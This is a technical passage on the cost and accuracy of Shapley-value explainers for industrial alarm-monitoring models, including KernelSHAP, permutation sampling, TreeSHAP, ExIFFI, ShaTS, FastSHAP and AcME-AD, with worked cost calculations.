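Permutation sampling uses the joining-order definition directly. The explainer draws a random order of the sensors and starts with all of them at background values. It then switches them to their alarm values one at a time in that order, recording how much the score changes at each step. Averaging each sensor's changes over many orders gives its attribution.

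In the three-sensor model, the order $b$, $c$, $a$ gives 0 to $b$, 4 to $c$ and 2 to $a$. The reverse order gives 2 to $a$, 0 to $c$ and 4 to $b$. Averaging the two gives 2 for each sensor, which is the exact Shapley value. Averaging any order with its reverse gives exact values when the model has no interactions among three or more features, because each member of an interacting pair comes second in one of the two orders.

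The changes in one order add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so this method also guarantees efficiency. Each order needs $M - 1$ new coalition values, since the empty and full coalitions are the same every time. In the reference case that is 51 coalitions, or 5,100 model rows, which take 51 milliseconds.

With every coalition included, KernelSHAP and permutation sampling give algebraically equal Shapley values for the same $v$, although Michael's and Christian's Blog calls exact KernelSHAP an approximation of the permutation method. In the blog's first test, on random forests with three features, the results differed only by rounding error. In a second test, which added an unused fourth feature, the mean absolute difference was still below 0.00003 and must come from the software.

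### The cost of a sampled explanation

The time for a sampled explanation is

$$\text{time} = K \times m \times t + \text{regression time}$$

where $K$ is the number of coalitions. Permutation sampling has no regression. The current documentation for SHAP's KernelExplainer gives a default of $2M + 2{,}048$ coalitions. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* and the GPU version from RAPIDS use the same default. In the reference case, $K$ is 2,152, which means 215,200 model rows and about 2.2 seconds.

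This setting, `nsamples`, is the number of subsets, each of which the model has to score against every background row. Seldon's definition makes this clear, but the SHAP documentation defines the setting as the "number of times to re-evaluate the model when explaining each prediction". A reader who took that to mean 2,152 model rows would expect an answer in 22 milliseconds, which is 100 times too short.

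At a fixed budget, the number of model rows KernelSHAP evaluates is proportional to the number of coalitions and to the number of background rows, so the common claim that it takes exponential time is mistaken. Under the default rule, doubling the sensors from 52 to 104 adds only 104 coalitions, which increases the number of model rows by about 5%.

The number of background rows usually has a much larger effect. SHAP's developers suggest using the whole training set as background data for small problems. With 10,000 stored rows, the reference case would need 21.5 million model rows and take 215 seconds, which is over the 3-minute limit. The R package's default of 200 rows would double the reference time to 4.3 seconds.

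The time per row also needs measuring under realistic conditions. The 10 microseconds is an assumed time for large batches. If the same model took 1 millisecond per row when called one row at a time, the default explanation would take more than three and a half minutes. At 0.3 milliseconds per row it would take about 65 seconds, close to the 62 seconds that Zaccaria and colleagues measured for KernelSHAP.

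The regression takes little computing time in comparison. In the usual formulation, the matrix it inverts has one row and one column per feature, so its size doesn't depend on the number of coalitions. Building it for 2,152 coalitions and 52 sensors takes about 6 million multiplications, which a computer does in milliseconds. Dandolo and colleagues, however, attribute the growth in computing time to the size of this matrix.

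Since version 0.47, SHAP's KernelExplainer has kept only ten features in the regression unless the user changes the `l1_reg` setting. This default affects the attributions more than the computing time. In the reference case, at least 42 sensors would get an attribution of exactly zero. The remaining attributions would still add up to the full difference from the baseline, so they would include any credit that belonged to those 42 or more sensors. Earlier versions used a different rule, so two studies can both report "KernelSHAP with default settings" and have run different procedures.

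### How the error depends on the budget

Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Suppose a sensor's marginal contribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 across orders. Averaging 42 orders, which takes about as much computation as KernelSHAP's default budget, gives a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{42} \approx 0.031$. Reducing it to 0.015 takes 168 orders and 8.6 seconds.

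*Shapley Values* (2025) gives the corresponding large-sample result for KernelSHAP and tests it on a four-feature example. It also shows that if the model has no interactions, the regression is exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine every coefficient. The sampling error therefore comes from interactions, so two models with the same number of sensors can need very different numbers of sampled coalitions.

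An engineer who needs a guarantee can use a worst-case bound. In *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a theorem about permutation sampling implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every attribution is within

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2M/\delta)}{R}}$$

of its true value after $R$ orders, where $B$ is the largest possible size of a marginal contribution. For a score between 0 and 1, $B$ is at most 1.

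In the earlier alarm example, two sensors had attributions of 0.45 and 0.25. To be sure of ranking them correctly, an engineer needs errors below 0.1. With 95% confidence, the bound requires about 1,530 orders. The costs in the reference case compare as follows:

| Calculation | Coalition values | Model rows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{17}$ | about 143,000 years |
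| KernelSHAP, default budget | 2,152 | 215,200 | 2.2 seconds |
| KernelSHAP, four times the default | 8,608 | 860,800 | 8.6 seconds |
| Permutation sampling, 42 orders | 2,142 | 214,200 | 2.1 seconds |
| Permutation sampling, 1,530 orders | 78,030 | 7.8 million | 78 seconds |

The guaranteed ranking fits within 3 minutes but not within 30 seconds. For 42 orders, the bound allows an error of 0.6, which is too large to be useful for a score that runs from 0 to 1. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for any sensor that could move the score across its whole range. If no marginal contribution exceeds 0.1, the guaranteed error for 42 orders drops to 0.06. In practice, it is better to measure the spread on past alarms and use the bound as a check.

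Adding features raises the number of coalitions KernelSHAP must sample to reach a given error. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that, up to a constant factor, $M \log^4 M$ coalitions are enough for KernelSHAP's error to follow the square-root law if the coalition values are bounded and the leading part of the total squared error grows at most in proportion to $M$. At that rate, going from 52 to 104 sensors multiplies the number of sampled coalitions by about 3.8, compared with $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ for an exact calculation. Because the constant is unknown, the result does not establish whether 2,152 coalitions are enough for 52 sensors.

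Direct tests of accuracy are also limited. Boetius and colleagues point out that researchers usually evaluate these estimators on tiny neural networks or other kinds of model, because the tests need exact values for comparison. Errors measured on those models may not carry over to a large monitoring network.

Sampling more coalitions does not correct for poorly chosen background data. As $K$ grows, the estimates approach the exact Shapley values computed with the 100 stored background rows, and these values may differ from those computed with data covering the plant's full range of normal operation.

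### Time windows and memory

Many monitoring models take a window of recent samples as input instead of a single sample, and each reading in the window is a separate feature. A window of 10 time steps with 69 features per step has 690 inputs, which form about $5 \times 10^{207}$ coalitions.

The default budget rises only from 2,152 coalitions to 3,428, so with 100 background rows and the same time per row, the explanation takes 3.4 seconds instead of 2.2. But KernelSHAP now has to estimate 690 coefficients, which leaves about 5 coalitions per coefficient, compared with 41 in the reference case. Keeping the ratio at 41 would take about 28,600 coalitions and 29 seconds, or longer if the model is slower on larger inputs.

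With permutation sampling, going from 52 features to 690 takes about 18 times as much computation for the same guarantee, so the 78-second calculation would take more than 23 minutes. The worst-case bound requires only about a third more orders, because it grows logarithmically with the number of features, but each order needs 689 new coalition values instead of 51. Treating all the readings from one sensor as a single player avoids most of the increase.

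Memory can run out before time does. A simple implementation builds every filled row before it runs the model, which takes

$$K \times m \times M \times 8 \text{ bytes}$$

with standard 8-byte numbers. The reference case needs about 90 megabytes. The 690-input window needs 1.9 gigabytes at the default budget, and nearly 16 gigabytes at 28,600 coalitions. Parallel workers each need their own copy, so the 21 workers from the earlier throughput example would take about 40 gigabytes even at the default. SHAP's KernelExplainer has an option, off by default, that frees unused memory after each explanation round.

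A more reliable solution is to process the coalitions in batches, keeping only the average score for each coalition and discarding the filled rows. With 100 coalitions per batch, the rows for the 690-input window take about 55 megabytes, however many coalitions are evaluated in total. The batches still have to be large enough for the model to run at full speed.

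## Computing Shapley values faster

With default settings, KernelSHAP takes about 2.2 seconds in the reference case, so a plant with a 30-second limit may not need anything faster. Slow models, long time windows and alarm floods can still make it exceed the limit. Before giving up Shapley values, an engineer can use the structure of a tree model, treat each group of readings as a single player, sample more efficiently, or train a network to predict the attributions.

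### Exact values for tree models

A decision tree passes a row through a series of splits, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until the row reaches a leaf that holds the output. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or a gradient-boosted model, averages or adds the outputs of many trees. TreeSHAP, an explainer in the SHAP library, uses this structure to compute exact Shapley values in polynomial time.

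Because of additivity, TreeSHAP can explain each tree separately, with one background row at a time, and then combine the results. Take a single leaf. A filled row, with alarm values for the coalition and background values for everything else, reaches the leaf only if it passes every split on the way there. Each sensor in those splits falls into one of four cases:

- Its alarm value and its background value both pass, so the sensor makes no difference to this leaf.
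- Only its alarm value passes, so the sensor has to be in the coalition.
- Only its background value passes, so the sensor has to be out of the coalition.
- Neither value passes, so no filled row can reach the leaf.

Suppose the leaf's output is $w$, $p$ sensors have to be in, and $q$ have to be out. Now let the sensors join in a random order. A sensor that has to be in adds $w$ if it joins after the other $p-1$ and before all $q$. The chance of that gives it an attribution of

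$$w\,\frac{(p-1)!\;q!}{(p+q)!}$$

A sensor that has to be out removes $w$ if it joins after all $p$ and before the other $q-1$, so its attribution is

$$-w\,\frac{p!\;(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}$$

Adding these up over all the leaves gives exact Shapley values without listing a single coalition.

We can check this method on the earlier score, $2a + 4bc$. For sensors that read 0 or 1, two trees reproduce the score. One returns 2 if $a$ is high, and the other returns 4 if $b$ and $c$ are both high. Reaching the leaf worth 4 requires both $b$ and $c$ to be in the coalition, so each gets $4 \times 1!\,0!/2! = 2$. The leaf worth 2 depends only on $a$, so $a$ gets 2. These values match the ones we computed earlier using eight coalitions.

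An ensemble of 500 trees with 64 leaves each, explained against 100 background rows, has 3.2 million combinations of leaf and background row. With six splits per path, that requires about 19 million comparisons, which compiled code can do in a fraction of a second. This count doesn't depend on the number of sensors, so explaining a model with 690 inputs takes no more computation than explaining one with 52 if the trees are the same size.

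The calculation works only if the output is a sum or average of leaf values. Ensembles that vote on a class are NP-hard to explain, as the previous section described. If a boosted model converts its sum into a probability, the exact attributions add up to the change in the sum before conversion. SHAP also has a version of TreeSHAP that uses no background data. At a split on an absent sensor, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. This defines a different $v$, so the two versions can give different attributions for the same alarm.

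### Fast scores for isolation forests

The isolation forest is a popular anomaly detector made of random trees. Each split uses a random sensor and a random threshold, and a few splits are usually enough to separate an unusual row from the rest. Rows with a smaller average depth in the trees therefore get higher anomaly scores.

Two explainers compute feature scores directly from these trees. DIFFI follows a row down each tree and credits the sensor used at each split, giving more credit when the split is uneven or close to the top. ExIFFI does something similar for extended isolation forests, whose splits cut at an angle and so involve several sensors at once. *Enhancing interpretability and generalizability in extended isolation forests* (Arcudi, Frizzo and colleagues, 2024) defines a sensor's credit at a split as the number of training points before the split, divided by the number that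 end up on the row's side, times the size of the sensor's coefficient. In the paper's example, a split divides 100 points into 90 and 10, and the row is among the 10, so coefficients of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 earn credits of 5, 7 and 2. ExIFFI adds up each sensor's credits over all splits and trees and divides by the total size of its coefficients, so a sensor does not score higher just because the random splits used it often.

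These scores are not Shapley values. They are never negative, they do not add up to the anomaly score, and they involve no comparison with a background row. The differences between sensors can be small. *Interpretable Data-driven Anomaly Detection in Industrial Processes with ExIFFI* (Frizzo, Borsatti and colleagues, 2024) ranks the sensors for a known fault in the Tennessee Eastman simulation. The documented root cause came second with 2.528, behind a temperature it directly affects, with 2.538. The eighth sensor scored 2.494.

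The advantage is speed. Frizzo and colleagues timed one explanation with each method:

| Explainer | Models it can explain | Tennessee Eastman | PIADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExIFFI | Isolation forests, including extended ones | 0.009 s | 0.01 s |
| DIFFI | Standard isolation forests | 0.082 s | 0.07 s |
| AcME-AD | Any | 4.02 s | 7.09 s |
| KernelSHAP | Any | 112.42 s | 138.94 s |

They describe the model-specific methods as up to 100 times faster than the model-agnostic ones. That matches the gap between DIFFI and AcME-AD on PIADE, but on the Tennessee Eastman data ExIFFI was about 450 times faster than AcME-AD and about 12,500 times faster than KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's time depends heavily on the setup. It used 712 of the 35,600 rows (2%) as background data, and with 100 rows it would have taken about 16 seconds. ExIFFI also ran partly in C, a fast compiled language. DIFFI was the fastest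 explainer in the timing experiments by Arcudi and colleagues, so the order of the top two depends on the implementation.

Some evidence suggests that ExIFFI ranks features well. Frizzo and colleagues removed features in order of importance and measured how well the detector still worked. ExIFFI scored 11.9, AcME-AD 9.3, DIFFI 6.8 and KernelSHAP 6.0, where higher is better. The comparison is uneven because DIFFI explained a different detector and KernelSHAP's ranking came from only the 100 most anomalous rows. The test also evaluates one ranking for the whole data set, while an operator needs a ranking for a single alarm. Arcudi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the explanations with plant experts.

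They also trained a random forest to copy the detector, then read feature importances from the copy. This method's average score over 16 data sets was lower than ExIFFI's for every type of isolation forest they tested. An engineer who imitates a neural network with trees to use TreeSHAP should also expect somewhat worse explanations, because the attributions would describe the imitation rather than the network.

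TreeSHAP can compute exact Shapley values for the average depth in a standard isolation forest, because each split uses only one sensor. ExIFFI is most useful for extended isolation forests, where TreeSHAP doesn't work because each angled split combines several sensors.

### Grouping readings into fewer players

The SWaT experiments by Franco de la Peña and colleagues use the same 690-input window as the previous section. Its ten samples have 69 features each, but these come from 44 sensors and actuators, because each valve or pump has one on/off feature for each of its states. Their method, ShaTS, treats each device as a single player, so a coalition either keeps all of a device's readings in the window or replaces them all with readings from a background window.

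The usual alternative is to compute 690 attributions and add up the ones that belong to each device. Both methods divide the same total, but the shares can differ. Suppose the score rises by 0.8 only if a valve reads "closed" in all ten samples and the flow behind it is high in the last one. The rise requires all 11 readings, so each gets 1/11 of the credit. Adding these up by device gives the valve 0.73 and the flow sensor 0.07. If the two devices are the players instead, each gets 0.4.

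Grouping a device's readings before computing Shapley values can give a different result from computing a value for each reading and adding them up. Grouping first defines a different game, in which each coalition contains either all of a device's readings or none. Both results are correct Shapley values for their own game. The grouped version is usually more useful to an operator, who can inspect a valve but not one of its ten readings. It also avoids filled rows in which a valve is both open and closed. The two methods agree if no interaction involves readings from more than one device.

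Franco de la Peña and colleagues compared ShaTS with KernelSHAP followed by adding up, using a neural network that detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. For each detected attack, they checked whether the top-ranked device was one that the attackers had manipulated. They did the same for the testbed's six processes, such as filtration and reverse osmosis:

| Top-ranked item is correct | ShaTS | KernelSHAP, added up afterwards |
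|---|---|---|
| Device, according to the paper's text | 14 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Device, counted from its table of attacks | 13 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Process, in both text and table | 19 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

The text and the table differ by one attack for each method, so the gap between the methods is the same in both. In one attack on a water quality sensor, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the credit, while the added-up version gave it 17.8% and ranked another sensor just above it. ShaTS identified other targets by narrow margins. In an attack on a pump, for example, it ranked the pump first with 9.1%, ahead of a valve with 8.7%.

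It's not clear how much of this improvement comes from grouping. KernelSHAP's default budget of 3,428 coalitions was small for 690 values, so its attributions were probably noisy. ShaTS had a budget of 880 coalitions for each device and needs the score of each coalition with and without that device. If the software shares none of these scores between devices, ShaTS needs up to 77,440 coalition values, about 23 times as many as KernelSHAP. A comparison with equal numbers of model rows would separate the effect of grouping from that of the larger budget. 12.1% of the 500 background windows were themselves anomalous, so both methods explained the difference from a mixture of normal operation and attacks.

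ShaTS was also faster than KernelSHAP. Franco de la Peña and colleagues tried 500 to 8,000 coalitions with 10 to 320 background windows. ShaTS met their one-second limit in most of these settings, and KernelSHAP missed it more often. ShaTS always fit in the graphics card's 16 GB of memory, but KernelSHAP often needed more, and at the largest setting it also ran out of main memory.

The memory saving probably comes from processing the coalitions in batches, which a KernelSHAP implementation could also do. Grouping alone doesn't save this memory, because a filled window has 690 inputs in either method.

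Grouping helps directly when windows get longer. In another experiment, the budget stayed at 2,000 coalitions and 40 background windows while the window grew from 2 samples to 60. The time for ShaTS hardly changed, while KernelSHAP soon passed one second. KernelSHAP's regression grew from 138 unknown values to 4,140, while ShaTS's stayed at 44. From 30 samples upward, KernelSHAP had at least 2,070 unknowns, too many for 2,000 coalitions to determine, so its answers became unreliable as well as slow to compute.

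Shapley values can be calculated exactly when there are few enough groups. Six processes form only 64 coalitions, which take 64 milliseconds to evaluate at the reference speed with 100 background rows. Franco de la Peña and colleagues used sampling here too, with a budget of 120 coalitions per process, although only 32 exist for each.

An engineer could build on this by finding the top-ranked process first and then splitting only that process into its devices. The filtration process has eight active devices, so keeping the other five processes whole gives 13 players, and an exact calculation takes 8.2 seconds. Reverse osmosis, the largest process, has 12 devices. Splitting it gives 17 players, and the calculation takes 131 seconds, which meets a 3-minute limit but not a 30-second one.

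Grouping readings loses detail. If one reading in a group raises the score and another lowers it by the same amount, the group can have an attribution near zero. A device-level explanation also doesn't show when in the window the problem began. A separate ShaTS run that groups readings by time step can show this. The same approach can be applied to vibration signals, with short stretches of the signal as the players.

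### Getting more from each model row

*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) shows that many sampling methods are linear transformations of randomly chosen coalition values. The methods differ in which coalitions they choose and how they weight them, so an engineer can often reduce the error by changing either one, without changing the model or adding computers.

So far, every coalition has used all 100 background rows. Permutation sampling can instead pick one background row at random for each joining order, and the average over many orders still approaches the Shapley value for the full set of 100. In the reference case, this reduces the model rows needed per order from 5,100 to 51, so 214,200 rows are enough for 4,200 orders instead of 42.

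Each order gives a noisier result, but the estimate is more precise because there are many more orders. If the score lies between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a marginal contribution cannot exceed 1, so the standard error is at most $1/\sqrt{4200} \approx 0.015$, compared with 0.031 in the earlier calculation with 42 orders. If the standard deviation is 0.4, about 170 orders are enough to reach 0.031, and they take less than 0.1 seconds.

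A good sampler also uses each coalition value for several sensors. Basic Monte Carlo estimates each sensor's Shapley value separately. Complementary sampling compares the value of a coalition with that of all the sensors outside it, and each comparison improves the estimate for every sensor. *LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026) compared one such method, CCN, with basic Monte Carlo on ten data sets with 4 to 55 features. After 1,000 iterations each, CCN's error was 30% to 50% lower, and it took between a ninth and a sixth of the time.

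That result is less impressive than it sounds, because basic Monte Carlo is a weak baseline. In the same tests, an unbiased version of KernelSHAP had a far smaller error. On a diabetes data set with eight features, KernelSHAP's error was 0.004 and CCN's was 0.164, though KernelSHAP took about twice as long. By the square-root law, CCN would need roughly 1,700 times as many samples to match it. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the programs fill in absent features, which more sampling would not fix. A claim that a new sampler is ten times faster is therefore of little use unless the sampler was also compared with a well-tuned KernelSHAP.

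Stopping early can save more time than using a better sampler. For most alarms, the attributions only need to be precise enough to show which sensors rank first. In the alarm with attributions of 0.45 and 0.25, suppose each order uses one background row and the standard deviation across orders is 0.4. After 400 orders, which take 0.2 seconds, each attribution has a standard error of 0.02. The standard error of the difference is at most 0.04, so the gap of 0.2 is at least five standard errors. The worst-case guarantee in the previous section required 78 seconds for the same ranking.

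A program that checks the gap repeatedly gets more chances to stop on a fluke, so it should wait for a wide margin, such as four standard errors. It also needs a maximum number of orders. If two sensors are still too close to separate at that point, the display can show them as tied.

### Training a network to output the attributions

All of these methods do their work after the alarm. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, moved most of it to an earlier training phase. Their explainer is a neural network that takes a row and returns all of its attributions in one pass. Training repeats three steps:

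1. Pick a training row and a random coalition, using KernelSHAP's weights as probabilities.
2. Let the network predict the row's attributions.
3. Add up the predictions for the coalition's members, compare the sum with $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$, and adjust the network to reduce the squared difference.

FastSHAP trains a network by fitting KernelSHAP's regression across the whole training set, so training doesn't require true Shapley values. The network's attributions may not add up to the right total, so FastSHAP divides the gap equally among the features. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never moves the attributions further from the true values overall.

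By default, FastSHAP also trains a second network, called a surrogate, that accepts rows with missing features. The surrogate estimates a coalition's worth in one pass instead of averaging over background rows. However, it approximates the conditional expectation, so the explanations can give credit to a sensor that the monitoring model ignores. Engineers who want background filling can train FastSHAP with that instead of a surrogate. Jethani and colleagues tested this on one data set and found it accurate there too.

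On three data sets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per row to match FastSHAP's accuracy. That is close to the default of 2,152 coalitions in the reference case, so FastSHAP is about as accurate as an ordinary KernelSHAP run, and much faster. Only KernelSHAP gets more accurate when the operator can wait longer, because FastSHAP's trained network gives a fixed answer for each row.

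**Faster training.** FastSHAP evaluates new coalitions in every pass through the training data. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes a version that trains faster by evaluating a fixed set of coalitions once and storing the results. With 10,000 training rows, 32 coalitions per row and background filling, the reference model takes 320 seconds to evaluate the fixed set. Evaluating new coalitions in each of 100 passes would take almost nine hours.

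Another option is to train the network on rough estimates of the Shapley values, as SimSHAP does in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*. If the errors in these estimates are random, they partly cancel because the network fits many similar rows at once. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) found that this approach and FastSHAP have similar errors for the same total computation, and that both are much more accurate than running KernelSHAP separately on each row.

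Napolitano and Cagliero's LightningSHAP merges the surrogate and the explainer into one network. It predicts the model's output for a coalition by summing the attributions for that coalition. On medium and large data sets, training and using LightningSHAP took 25% to 60% less time in total than earlier neural estimators. On the two smallest, it took about 50% longer to train than FastSHAP.

FastSHAP and LightningSHAP explain an existing monitoring model, while two newer methods replace that model with one that produces its own attributions.

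*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduced ViaSHAP, a model that predicts an attribution for each feature and adds them up to get its output. Its training penalises both prediction errors and attributions that do not behave like Shapley values. The best versions used Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection between units. On 25 data sets, they predicted about as well as random forests and XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program. Versions built from ordinary neural networks predicted worse than all the competitors. ViaSHAP's attributions were more accurate than those of a FastSHAP network trained to explain the same model.

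*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) applies this idea in ShapPFN, a model pretrained on 256,000 synthetic data sets. From a table of labelled examples and the new row, ShapPFN returns a prediction and its attributions without further training. Over 14 data sets, the average explanation time fell from 610 seconds with KernelSHAP to 0.06 seconds. The attributions agreed closely with KernelSHAP's, with an $R^2$ of 0.963, where 1 is perfect agreement.

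A few slow cases greatly raise that average. KernelSHAP took 4,016 seconds on one data set, but the median was 114 seconds. If these times cover all 50 rows that Sena and Azevedo explained per data set, the 610-second average is about 12 seconds per explanation. None of the 14 data sets had more than 11 columns, and the synthetic training data had only two to five features, so the agreement may not hold for 52 sensors. ShapPFN's predictions were about as good as a random forest's, but slightly worse than those of TabPFN v2, a leading model of the same type.

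Sena and Azevedo also tested a version without the Shapley penalty. Its attributions still added up to the output, but the $R^2$ fell to 0.179, so a model that adds up one number per sensor does not automatically produce Shapley values.

| Method | Explains | What a change to the monitoring model requires |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | An existing model | Retraining the explainer, and the surrogate if there is one |
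| LightningSHAP | An existing model | Retraining one network |
| ViaSHAP | Itself | Nothing extra, since the model and the explainer are the same network |
| ShapPFN | Itself | New labelled examples as input, without retraining |

Both replacement methods were designed for labelled data. Many plants have few recorded faults and use detectors trained only on data from normal operation, so neither method is a direct substitute there.

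**When training saves time.** Suppose training takes half an hour, close to what FastSHAP needed on a census data set in Napolitano and Cagliero's tests. If each KernelSHAP explanation takes 2.2 seconds, training saves computing time only after about 820 explanations. A plant with one alarm every ten minutes reaches that number in six days. If the plant retrains its monitoring model every day, it must also retrain the explainer, which takes 30 minutes of computing a day and saves about 5.

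The number of explanations a network must produce to make up for its training time depends mostly on how slow the alternative is. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports this break-even point for a network that explains image classifiers and took 4.5 hours to train on four graphics cards. The network had to produce about 1,200 explanations to beat the slowest alternative and about 19,000 to beat the fastest. Shortening the training to two hours cut both numbers by more than half.

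Most plants would train an explainer either to shorten the wait during alarm floods or to serve a fast control loop. The Milford Haven flood would have kept one KernelSHAP worker busy for 10 of its 11 minutes, with a queue that grew whenever alarms bunched together, while a trained network would have had almost no queue.

Napolitano and Cagliero tested frequent retraining by updating the monitoring model and its explainer daily over a week of network intrusion data. LightningSHAP took up to 70% less total time than FastSHAP. But permutation sampling, which needs no training, had an error 11 to 14 times smaller than LightningSHAP's every day. A plant that retrains often also needs a fallback while the new explainer trains, because the old explainer still describes the old model.

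The biggest doubt about trained explainers is how well they explain alarms. Jethani and colleagues prove that an ideally trained FastSHAP network gives exact Shapley values, but only for inputs from the distribution it trained on. Alarms are by definition unusual, so if the training rows come from normal operation, the network has seen the fewest examples of the rows that operators need explained. The usual tests don't reveal this problem because they split a data set at random, so the test rows resemble the training rows.

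A better test leaves out entire fault types during training and compares the network's attributions for those faults with those from a long KernelSHAP run. Adding simulated faults to the training data should help, though a new kind of fault can still differ from all the faults in that data.

The system can also check each explanation as it arrives. It runs the monitoring model on, for example, 50 random coalitions for the alarm and compares each coalition's worth with the sum of its sensors' predicted attributions. In the reference case this takes 50 milliseconds. FastSHAP's correction makes all the attributions add up to the score even when individual values are wrong, so checking that total is not enough. Some mismatch is normal, because even exact Shapley values do not reproduce every coalition's worth when sensors interact. The threshold for flagging an explanation should therefore be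 based on the mismatch for past faults with known Shapley values.

Basaran and Dressler include a similar measure in fastSHAP-C, their version of FastSHAP for mobile networks. They report that it runs in 30% less time than FastSHAP, which is surprising because their published algorithm does the same work and then calculates two extra measures. If the check fails in a plant, the system can show the network's output as provisional and run KernelSHAP on that one alarm.

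## Explaining an alarm by changing one sensor at a time

An operator may only need to know whether the alarm would still have gone off if one sensor had read something else and every other reading had stayed the same. Perturbation explainers test this by changing the inputs and recording the output, without estimating the full Shapley average needed to divide the anomaly score among the sensors.

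Dandolo and colleagues designed AcME (Accelerated Model-agnostic Explanations), a perturbation explainer, for regression and classification models. *AcME-AD* (Zaccaria, Dandolo and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to anomaly detectors and needs only an anomaly score and an alarm threshold.

### How the method works

For one alarm, both versions follow the same steps:

1. Take the row of readings that set off the alarm.
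2. Pick one sensor and look up $Q$ quantiles of its past values. Quantile 0 is the lowest value on record, 0.5 is the median and 1 is the highest.
3. Make $Q$ copies of the alarm row, and replace the sensor's reading with a different quantile in each.
4. Run the model on the copies and record the scores.
5. Repeat for every sensor, then turn each sensor's $Q$ scores into one importance.

If a sensor reports categories, such as open and closed, the categories take the place of the quantiles.

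This method runs the model on $M \times Q$ rows for $M$ sensors. In the reference case with $Q = 20$, that is 1,040 rows and takes about 0.01 seconds, compared with 215,200 rows and 2.2 seconds for KernelSHAP's default. Adding background rows does not increase the number of model rows, because the method uses the stored data only for the quantiles, which a program can compute in advance. At this speed, explaining all 275 alarms in the Milford Haven flood would take about 3 seconds of computing.

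AcME's importance for sensor $j$ is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\left|\frac{\hat y_{j,q} - f(x)}{\mathrm{sd}(\hat y_j)}\right|\bigl(\max \hat y_j - \min \hat y_j\bigr)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for the original row, $\hat y_{j,q}$ is the output with sensor $j$ at quantile $q$, and sd is the standard deviation of the sensor's $Q$ outputs. When AcME explains a single prediction, it uses this number only to put the features in order on a plot.

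The last factor gives extra weight to features that can change the output a lot, even if only a few extreme values do so. In a test on house prices, AcME ranked the distance to employment centres higher than KernelSHAP did, because very short distances raised the predicted price sharply. In a plant, the most extreme recorded values may come from old faults or sensor glitches. Dandolo and colleagues suggest using only quantiles between 0.1 and 0.9 when outliers are a concern.

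### The four parts of an AcME-AD score

AcME-AD first rescales the anomaly score so that it runs from 0 to 1 and the alarm threshold is at 0.5. It then calculates four sub-scores for each sensor:

| Sub-score | Definition | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, $D$ | Highest score among the copies minus the lowest | 0.3 |
| Change, $C$ | 1 if some copies score as normal and others as anomalous, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |
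| Ratio, $R$ | Alarm score minus the lowest score, divided by $D$ | 0.2 |
| Distance to change, $T$ | 1 minus the distance, in quantiles, to the nearest value that switches the classification, or 0 if no value does | 0.2 |

The importance is the weighted sum $0.3D + 0.3C + 0.2R + 0.2T$, and users can choose other weights. The sum includes Change and Distance to change because operators want to know which sensors triggered the alarm as well as which ones raised the score.

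Suppose a sensor is at the highest value on record, and the model gives these scores when the explainer changes its reading:

| Quantile | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Delta is 0.56 − 0.47 = 0.09. Some of the scores are below 0.5 and some are above it, so Change is 1. The alarm score is the highest of the five, so Ratio is 0.09/0.09 = 1. The nearest reading that would make the row normal is the median, half the quantile range away, so Distance to change is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The importance is

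$$0.3(0.09) + 0.3(1) + 0.2(1) + 0.2(0.5) = 0.627$$

Delta contributes only 0.027 of this importance. Doubling the sensor's effect on the score, with the other three sub-scores unchanged, would raise the importance only to 0.654.

### When the importance is misleading

A sensor with almost no effect can have an importance of about 0.2, because Ratio divides by the range of scores that sensor produces. Suppose an alarm has a score of 0.56, and changing a thermometer's reading moves it between 0.5599 and 0.56. The thermometer's Delta is 0.0001, its Ratio is 1, and its importance is just over 0.2. Changing a flow sensor's reading moves the score between 0.51 and 0.61, so its Delta is 0.1, its Ratio is 0.5, and its importance is 0.13. The thermometer ranks higher, although the flow sensor's effect is 1,000 times larger.

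If a sensor has no effect, the formula for Ratio divides zero by zero. Engineers can solve both problems by setting Ratio to zero whenever Delta is below some minimum.

This weakness probably affects real rankings. Zaccaria and colleagues tested an isolation forest on glass chemistry data, with headlamp glass as one of the anomalous types. The detector caught 28 of the 29 headlamp samples. Changing the aluminium content could switch the classification of three of them. Barium and potassium could each switch two, magnesium could switch one, and the other five features could switch none. So for at least 20 of the 28 samples, Change and Distance to change were zero for every feature.

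Delta could not change the importance much either. It was at most about 0.04 in this experiment, which adds about 0.012 to the importance, while Ratio can add up to 0.2. For most of these samples, the ranking must have come almost entirely from Ratio, which showed no consistent ranking of the features when Zaccaria and colleagues examined it separately. Dividing each sensor's Delta by the largest Delta for that alarm would put Delta and Ratio on a similar scale.

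Importances are also not comparable between alarms. For an alarm that barely crosses the threshold, with a score of 0.501, a sensor that can lower the score by 0.002 may have an importance of 0.7. For a severe alarm with a score of 0.8, a sensor that can lower the score by 0.25 has an importance of only about 0.28, because the row is still anomalous at 0.55. AcME-AD ranks sensors across a data set by adding up their importances for each anomaly, so borderline anomalies can count for more than severe ones.

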